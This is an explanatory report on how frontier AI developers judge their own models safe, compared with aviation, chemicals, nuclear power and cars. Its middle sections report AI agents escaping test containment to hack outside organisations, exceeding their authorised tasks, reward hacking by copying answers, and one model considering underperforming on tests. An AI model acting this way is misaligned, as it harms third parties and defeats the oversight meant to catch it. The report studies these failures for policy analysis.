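A similar argument arose over the scope of Google's framework, which promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said that Google had carried out additional ones and that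 they showed the release was safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Gallagher's article presents the Midas Project's own findings, so its accounts of OpenAI, xAI and Google mainly give the accuser's side.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for a broader review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July and based on evidence gathered up to June 3. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to rivals' behaviour. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks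 across the board", though Anthropic still got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The grades probably reflect those views to some extent, but the finding about pledges depends on them much less, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. Its grades therefore describe companies' published practices, and a company with a good grade could still have made wrong safety determinations.

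### Agents that broke into other organisations' systems

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and had run them without the classifiers that protect its public versions.

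OpenAI relied on containment instead, describing the test environment as "highly isolated", with no network access except to install software packages through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in and took them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents had also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

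OpenAI was testing the models because they might be good at finding unknown flaws, so it had reason to expect that they would find one in their surroundings, even though it could hardly have known about that particular flaw. It also had more direct evidence from a monitoring tool, which on June 27 had alerted it to agents moving through its network using an improvised message board. An internal team had noticed the board a month earlier. After the alert, the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Of all the publicly known cases, the decision to continue is the closest to a plain error of judgment, because the staff who made it had received the warning. But it was a quick operational decision, made without the experts and written reasons that go into a decision to release a model.

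The technical report also identified training as a likely contributing cause. Models had sometimes received rewards after using methods that OpenAI had not intended. One model that was supposed to recreate a program instead exploited a flaw to access the original, copied the answer and received the reward for completing the task. OpenAI may therefore have been strengthening the behaviour that its containment had to withstand.

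After the breach, critics asked whether OpenAI had underrated the prototype. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is above High, needs further safeguards before development can continue. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the prototype seemed to meet the criteria for Critical, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought so too on a plain reading. OpenAI said it had deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it, and would consider the incident under the framework after finishing its investigation.

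The investigation turned up another breach, in Australia. On June 18 (early June 19 in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government agency. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, based on documents released in parliament, that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

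This case is more worrying than the Hugging Face breach in one respect. The Hugging Face models were instructed to hack something, even if OpenAI meant them to stay inside the test, whereas the Medicare agent had an ordinary research task and hacked the portal when it couldn't get the data it was looking for. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Whoever gave it that task and internet access must have thought, at least implicitly, that it didn't need them.

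OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, but the company did not tell Australia until September 10, when it emailed a Services Australia inbox for public tip-offs. That was 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports the government's anger about the delay. According to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), OpenAI replied that it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Australia caused some of the later delay, since the email's contents took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office.

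Other cases became public without OpenAI's help. Outside researchers documented that its agents had made over 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, in activity going back to mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had decided not to disclose this because it was similar to incidents the company had already shared. On September 9, Fortune (2026) reported outside data showing that OpenAI's agents' activity had been more widespread than previously believed.

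A week later OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy on disclosing such behaviour, and six incident reports. By October 16 it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). If OpenAI had been monitoring its agents well, it would have found most of these cases when they happened, rather than in a review that began after a break-in had become public.

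### Simulations connected to the internet

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code.

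In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic blamed the configuration only in part. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies attributed much of the trouble to minor operational mistakes that had allowed online access, and to tasks so difficult that the models cheated.

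OpenAI had overestimated how secure its test environment was. Anthropic wrongly believed that its environment was closed, a more basic mistake that somebody could have caught by checking the network connection before each test. It is hard to say how much these incidents count against Anthropic's June determination that the risk from misaligned behaviour was very low. A model that attacks a real company after being told that the company is fictional might behave well in ordinary use. But Anthropic concluded that the models had reason to doubt what they had been told and carried on anyway.

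Meta also said in August that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing, and Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Four large developers had therefore run tests that were less contained than they believed.

Safety testing is difficult partly because better tests are more dangerous. To find out what a model can do, testers remove its refusals and filters and give it better tools and more time, which leaves containment as the only protection for outsiders. This trade-off will get worse as models get better at hacking, because the most capable models need the most thorough tests and are also the most likely to escape during them.

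Most published determinations are about releasing a model to the public, but much of the danger arises earlier, when the company uses the model internally. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that companies had paid too little attention to the risks of using new models internally. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The law has a similar gap. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like those involving OpenAI's agents.

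### Models held back

Developers sometimes decide against their own commercial interest. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. The Future of Life Institute says the model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

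The research group Epoch AI later examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the ability to find them had improved in practice. This supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos, though less strongly than the company's own account would. Anthropic lost some sales, but probably not many, since Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on general release about two months later. The restriction may also have been good publicity, since potential customers could infer from it that the model was unusually powerful.

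In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

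OpenAI had stopped before. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that in July OpenAI described pausing a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In August OpenAI delayed an earlier Astra model while it re-evaluated its safety practices. These decisions are good evidence that a developer's safety tests can change its plans. OpenAI gave up a launch date in a close race with its rivals, which is hard to explain if self-certification is a formality and companies always find a way to release.

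Decisions to hold back a system are weaker evidence that the companies hold back enough. In the last section's example, even the lenient examiner held back 40 of the 100 unsafe systems, and the other 60 still reached the public. Timing also matters, because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the Hugging Face breach, when regulators, journalists and prosecutors were all watching it closely. Another accident would have been unusually expensive, so even a company that cared only about money would have been more cautious. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have made the same decision a year earlier, or will make it after public attention has moved on.

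### Counting what nobody reports

Outsiders can't calculate how often developers wrongly clear a system, because nobody publishes how many safety determinations developers make. Major public releases are easy to count, but developers also decide whether to run a test, let staff use a new model, or give an agent internet access. OpenAI's review found 19 cases among billions of agent runs, but that ratio is a poor measure of how often decisions were wrong, because a single decision about how to contain agents could apply to millions of runs.

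The estimate also depends on what share of mistakes becomes public. Suppose outsiders know of five false clearances. The true error rate would be 10% if developers made 100 determinations and half of the false ones became public, but about 0.6% if they made 1,000 and 90% of the false ones became public.

Developers disclosed most of the known incidents, which makes comparisons between companies unreliable. A developer that searches its old records and publishes the results will look worse than one that never searches, so a short list of published incidents does not show that a company's models are better behaved. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, which found it only because the Hugging Face incident prompted it to review earlier activity. METR's collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, relies mostly on public reporting, and METR warns that it cannot rule out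 much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed.

The gaps can also hide good decisions. If a developer finds a serious problem during training and fixes it or abandons the model, the public may never hear about it. GPT-6.1 Astra attracted attention because it had a planned release date.

An incident does not prove that the earlier judgment was unreasonable. A developer that correctly puts the risk of an accident at 1% will still have one about once in every hundred such decisions. To tell bad luck from bad judgment, an outsider has to know what evidence the developer had at the time and what the developer would have had to give up to act on it. The June 27 alert at OpenAI is unusual because the company published that information. In most of the other cases, outsiders know roughly what the models did but very little about who judged the precautions adequate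 or why.

Nearly all the known incidents involve hacking, which leaves traces in the victim's logs and usually in the developer's. False clearances in biology could be much harder to detect. If a model gave someone useful advice on growing a pathogen, the conversation might look like thousands of legitimate ones, and the person might take months to act on the advice or fail for unrelated reasons. The absence of a known biological incident is therefore weak support for determinations such as Anthropic's on Mythos 5, which the company itself considered a close judgment.

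## What happened when other industries certified their own safety?

Aircraft makers, chemical companies, nuclear operators and carmakers have all judged their own safety to some extent. Their records are easier to check than AI developers' records, because plane crashes are public and US law requires factories to report the toxic chemicals they release.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

A new airliner in the United States needs three kinds of certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA): one for the design, one for the factory's ability to reproduce it, and one for each finished plane. The FAA has never done all this work itself. Its predecessors relied on private individuals for inspections and tests in the 1920s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). Under a programme the FAA set up in 2005,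 a manufacturer's employees can certify its products on the agency's behalf. While they do so, they legally represent the FAA, not their employer. Boeing received this authority for all three kinds of certificate.

The FAA argues that delegating routine tasks lets its staff concentrate on new technology and safety-critical questions. This only works if the agency knows which parts of a design are new and critical. For the 737 MAX, it relied on Boeing to point them out.

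The MAX is a variant of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit farther forward, which affected the plane's tendency to pitch its nose up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when the plane seemed to be pitching up too far. MCAS used only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in a normal climb. If the pilots corrected it, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

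Boeing intended the 737 MAX's MCAS flight control software for extreme manoeuvres and later extended it to lower speeds within normal flight. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, reports that the FAA's test pilots knew of this change, and that Boeing told other FAA staff about it in briefings but played down its significance. Boeing had not identified MCAS as a significant change from earlier models, so the FAA did not focus on it. In September 2016 the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. Airlines began receiving the plane in May 2017, but the FAA did not get the full details of how MCAS worked until January 2019.

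By then one MAX had crashed. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the plane dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on March 10, 2019, killing 157 and bringing the death toll to 346.

Between the two crashes, the FAA also wrongly cleared the MAX to keep flying. It calculated that the plane would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times its limit of one per 10 million, and that the existing design would lead to about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. It decided that Boeing had to change the software, but judged that new instructions to pilots would control the risk until July 2019. The second crash came four months before that date.

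The FAA's oversight was thin. Its office for Boeing had 47 staff, 25 of them engineers and technical project managers, while about 1,500 Boeing employees acted on the FAA's behalf, or about 60 for each engineer or project manager. The Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General (2015) had told the FAA in 2011 to monitor these delegates better. In 2015 it found that the agency still had no comprehensive way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee them. Meanwhile, a joint report by government and industry had recommended using delegation more.

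Boeing's delegates also felt pressure from their employer. In a 2016 survey, almost 40% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 25% had felt it from outside their own chain of command. Boeing's certification organisation completed seven internal audits in 2018 and 2019. None found a violation of the rules on undue pressure, but two recorded doubts among the delegates about whether the company would protect someone who complained.

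Delegation may not have been the main cause of the crashes, though. A committee of aviation experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was appropriate and effective, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new design would not have made it safer. In its 2021 audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and noted that the agency had historically had an excellent safety record. Airliners became very safe under a system that had always involved some delegation. With the MAX, the flow of information from the company to the regulator failed. Prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and in January 2021 the company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle the case, most of it in compensation to airlines.

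Congress had changed the rules the month before. The FAA must now approve each delegate, and a manufacturer that interferes with a delegate's work breaks the law. A company that withholds safety-critical information about an airliner's design risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The FAA cannot delegate assessments of a system's safety until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. It also may not reward its own employees for meeting certification deadlines.

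These reforms did not quickly fix Boeing's problems. An expert panel required by the new law conducted over 250 interviews. Its report, published by the FAA, describes employees, including delegates, who questioned whether they could raise safety concerns without retaliation. In January 2024, a fuselage panel flew off a 737 MAX in midair. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged those processes ineffective.

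The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAX planes in 2019 and for 787s in 2022, then returned this authority in stages. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some planes in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026 the FAA gave Boeing back the authority for all of them, citing eight months of data (FAA, 2026). Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the company and the government inspectors had been issuing similar findings. This was a sensible trial, and few regulators have compared a company's judgments with their own so directly. But Boeing knew it was on trial and may have been more careful than usual.

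The trial also covered only whether each finished plane matched the approved design and was fit to fly. Both planes that crashed could have passed that check, because the flaw was in the design. The FAA now does more of the design review itself. It approved another variant, the MAX-7, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and how crews respond to alerts.

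### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of it, down from 30% in 1980. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices, covering subjects such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. The codes listed activities that companies had to carry out, but each company set its own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much.

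Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They used reports that factories filed with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. Between 130 and 160 of these companies belonged to the programme at any one time. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility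 of a given size and line of business would normally emit each year, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that amount. This let them compare a large pesticide factory with other pesticide factories instead of with a small paint plant.

Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the programme's good name. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. The pace picked up after 1990 among non-members, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme existed.

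King and Lenox advise caution about claiming that the programme slowed its members' improvement. They are more confident that it did not make members improve faster than non-members. When they controlled for lasting differences between companies, the negative effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That method can estimate the effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier, or they may already have made the easy improvements.

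They suggest that a shared code can hide the differences between careful and careless companies, because all of them can point to the same programme. Without a shared code, each company responds to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders can learn something from how the responses differ.

The association later required its members to have their management systems certified by outsiders. King wrote afterwards, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal report credited the research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. King also observed that the more successful programmes of this kind often use third parties to check compliance. This is encouraging, but the account comes from King, whose own research it credits. A comparison of members' emissions before and after certification would be stronger evidence.

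### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the electricity companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches the operators at work and grades the plant against INPO's standards. INPO does not publish the grades, but the industry's chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others.

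King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail and concluded in 1994 that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Many others share that view. US plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the end of the 1980s than at the start, and none has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island. But the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after that accident. And because every company with a working reactor joined INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox could for Responsible Care. The case for INPO therefore depends mostly on histories and the judgment of insiders.

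Those insiders had strong reasons to care about each other's plants. Rees called his book *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed that a second serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them. They also had money at stake, since they jointly owned an insurer that required its members to belong to INPO and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. Because electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies, they could share their methods without losing customers to each other.

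INPO also had the backing of the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, suggests how much this backing mattered. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better after that. INPO told the owner's board that the company's leadership was at fault, and its top executives soon left.

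Industry and government inspectors can both miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up over several years, during which INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant.

### Carmakers, recalls and Volkswagen

American carmakers don't need government approval of a car's safety before they sell it. Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards and the manufacturer certifies that its cars meet them. Many of the standards set numerical limits, such as the maximum forces on a dummy's head and chest in a crash test. Anyone with the right equipment can repeat such a test, and each year NHTSA buys cars from dealers and pays laboratories to test them. A manufacturer that learns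 of a safety defect has five working days to report it and must then repair the cars for free. Injured people can also sue.

Americans now die on the road at less than a quarter of the 1966 rate per mile driven. Better roads, seat belt laws and campaigns against drunk driving account for much of the decline, so it is weak evidence about the effect of self-certification. It does show that cars can become much safer while manufacturers certify their own compliance.

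The system works less well for dangers that the standards don't cover. Some General Motors cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Company engineers knew of the problem for about a decade, and NHTSA twice decided not to open an investigation. General Motors began recalling 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

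For exhaust emissions, by contrast, a carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a model, but it runs most of the tests itself. Beginning with its 2009 models, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software let the pollution controls work properly during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

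Outsiders caught Volkswagen by testing its cars on ordinary roads. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit organisation, fitted the cars with portable instruments and reported in 2014 that one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software, and the scandal cost the company more than €30 billion.

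Letting the manufacturer run the tests was only part of the problem. The car would have passed the same laboratory test if the EPA had run it. The tests were predictable, and for years no regulator routinely checked diesel cars on the road. Requiring approval before sale did not help either, because the EPA based its approval on results that the software had produced to satisfy the agency.

### Which of these protections frontier AI has

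The four industries differed in whether they had measurable standards, who inspected them, what penalties they faced, and how much one company's failure hurt the others (shared fate). The table's row for chemicals describes the programme before outside certification.

| | Measurable standards | Inspection | Sanctions | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Detailed, but Boeing judged which design changes were significant | A small FAA office overseeing many Boeing delegates | Grounding, loss of authority, prosecution | Weak, since Airbus can gain from Boeing's troubles |
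| Chemicals | None for results | Members assessed themselves | Expulsion, which the association never used | Strong for reputation |
| Nuclear power | Detailed standards and plant data | Peers and the regulator | Peer pressure, higher premiums, shutdown | Strong |
| Cars | Numerical limits | Government tests of cars bought from dealers | Recalls, fines, lawsuits | Weak |
| Frontier AI | Mostly thresholds that developers write | Outside testers, usually at the developer's invitation | Modest fines, occasional emergency orders | Partial |

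The chemical companies had a strong shared interest in their reputation but almost nothing else, and their programme has the poorest record of the four. Carmakers' fates are less closely tied, but independent tests, recalls and lawsuits seem to make up for that. This suggests that a common reputation cannot replace inspection and sanctions. One reason, according to Lenox (2004) in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, is that failures of self-regulation often harm the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

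Frontier AI has few measurable standards. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) distinguishes rules that specify the results a company must achieve from rules that require it to assess its own risks and write a plan for managing them. Car safety standards are mostly the first kind. Responsible Care's codes resembled the second kind, as does California's SB 53, although the state can at least fine a developer that breaks the rules it set for itself. But developers can choose rules that are easy to follow, and a threshold like Anthropic's for novel weapons takes far more judgment to apply than a limit on the force to a crash-test dummy's head.

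AI inspection is further along than inspection was in the early years of Responsible Care, since METR, the UK AI Security Institute and others test some models before release. Still, Brundage and colleagues write that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. NHTSA buys cars and tests whether they meet legal standards, but no regulator does the same for AI models. AI developers don't routinely inspect each other either. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published the results, but neither had the access to staff, records and daily operations that an INPO team gets.

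The fines in state law are small for companies of this size. The export controls on Fable 5 were much more severe and had about the same effect as grounding an aircraft. But the FAA grounds planes under standing powers and published safety standards, whereas the government had no agreed standard for how much a jailbreak must reveal before a model is unsafe. Developers cannot easily prepare for a sanction like that, so it may do little to encourage them to make careful safety determinations.

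Like nuclear operators, AI developers would probably all face strict rules if one company's model caused a catastrophe. But they also compete for the same customers, which the nuclear operators did not. If a rival had a moderate accident, a developer might gain more from the rival's lost sales than it lost from damage to the industry's reputation. In this respect AI is more like aviation than nuclear power. Overall, AI's safety arrangements look most like Responsible Care, but with better outside testing and somewhat more legal backing.

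The comparison with AI is imperfect, partly because these are famous cases and not a random sample of industries. AI also changes faster. The FAA took almost a decade to approve the MAX-7, while AI developers often replace their models within months, so an inspection on INPO's two-year cycle would miss several generations. Regulators of planes and cars can count accidents per hour or per mile. The FAA could estimate the MAX's risk within weeks of the first crash, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance that a new model will help someone start an epidemic.

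Correcting a mistake can be easier or harder with AI. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone at once, whereas a car recall takes months and never reaches every car. But nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it or its developer has published it for download.

AI systems also face people who deliberately look for weaknesses. Aircraft engineers can estimate how often a sensor will fail by chance, but a jailbreak that works once can work every time, and its inventor can share it.

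Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test, but an AI model might learn to recognise one without anyone intending it. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered underperforming, which is a small hint of this. If a model behaved differently whenever it detected a test, its results could mislead the developer along with everyone else, and a more honest developer would not necessarily get a more accurate result.

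## Can a company separate its safety judges from its business?

The Boeing engineers who certified planes for the FAA were paid by Boeing, and many reported undue pressure. People who judge the safety of AI models at the companies that build them are in much the same position. A company can partly protect them by separating their work from its business.

### Three lines of defence

Many large companies use the three lines model to separate the people who judge risks from those who run the business. The first line is the operating teams, who build and sell the product and manage its risks from day to day. The second is risk, legal and compliance staff, who advise the operating teams and challenge their work. The third is internal auditors, who check the other two lines and report to the board of directors. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company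 could apply this structure. Research leads would test an AI model and fix its problems, risk staff would ask whether the tests were hard enough, and auditors would look for ways people could get around the company's rules.

Risk staff are in the weakest position because they belong to management, often work closely with the people they are supposed to challenge, and may adopt the same attitude to risk. They may also lack the expertise to argue, or fail to realise that they see only what the operating teams choose to show them. Auditors have more protection because they answer to the board. They also give its outside directors, who work part-time, a source of information other than the executives. But auditors often review a decision only after the company has made it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that senior management can capture them,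 and that their value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice.

In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Some evidence supports internal audit by itself. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger decline in risk than managers of other units, though the risk may not have actually declined.

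A safety officer who can stop a release has more power than an auditor, unless the chief executive appoints the officer, sets the officer's pay and can reverse the decision. A board committee can overrule the chief executive, but it meets only occasionally and, unless safety staff can brief it directly, gets most of its information from executives. A protected channel for complaints lets a worried engineer bypass a manager who won't listen, but it works only if someone else receives the complaint and has to investigate it.

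### What the developers have set up

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, executives can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The chief executive or a designee has the final say within management. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update for the Paris AI summit that the committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. The committee can use this power only if it hears about a disputed release in time.

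When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). This formally excludes profit from those decisions. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director who thinks OpenAI is the best company to build it could sincerely conclude that a fast release serves the mission.

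OpenAI's safety arrangements below board level are in dispute. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI told The Next Web that the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that no single team now has a full view of the risks. Specialists may judge their own subjects better, and Jain can combine their findings. But Schuett warns that when several teams share responsibility, each may assume that another is handling a risk. For example, an agent that hacked into a laboratory to steal biological data would concern at least two of OpenAI's leaders, the one for cybersecurity and the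 one for biology and chemistry.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then send the report and the internal feedback on it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the board and the Trust to approve a report only if a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose similar risks. A close judgment about a threshold, like the one on Mythos 5 and novel weapons, does not trigger this requirement by itself.

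The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases under it and receives complaints that someone has broken it. This gives one person a great deal of control over the rules and how they are applied. The policy has no rules on who appoints the officer, how Anthropic pays them or what other work they may do. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan had the standing to stop a release and understood the models very well, but as a co-founder he had close ties to the business.

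Anthropic's rules on complaints are better. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and can choose a recipient who doesn't answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all complaints, including those the company considers unfounded. At least 200 employees receive each unredacted Risk Report, so a lot of staff could notice if the public version left out something important. About once a year, outsiders check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

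Google relies on internal councils. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework assigned them to review the company's plans for models that approached a danger threshold. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, led one of the councils, and the chief operating officer co-chaired another. People this senior can change a launch, but they also help run the company that wants it. The framework described no way for a dissenting council member to reach the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

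None of these documents describes an internal audit team that reports to the board on catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, mentions legal and compliance reviews, and Anthropic promises regular internal reviews without saying who will do them. An audit team would be fairly cheap to add. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) traces the profession back to the 1930s, so developers would not have to invent its methods, although few auditors know much about AI.

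### Warnings inside OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees were already warning about weak security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which cites five people familiar with the matter. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The employees told top executives and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

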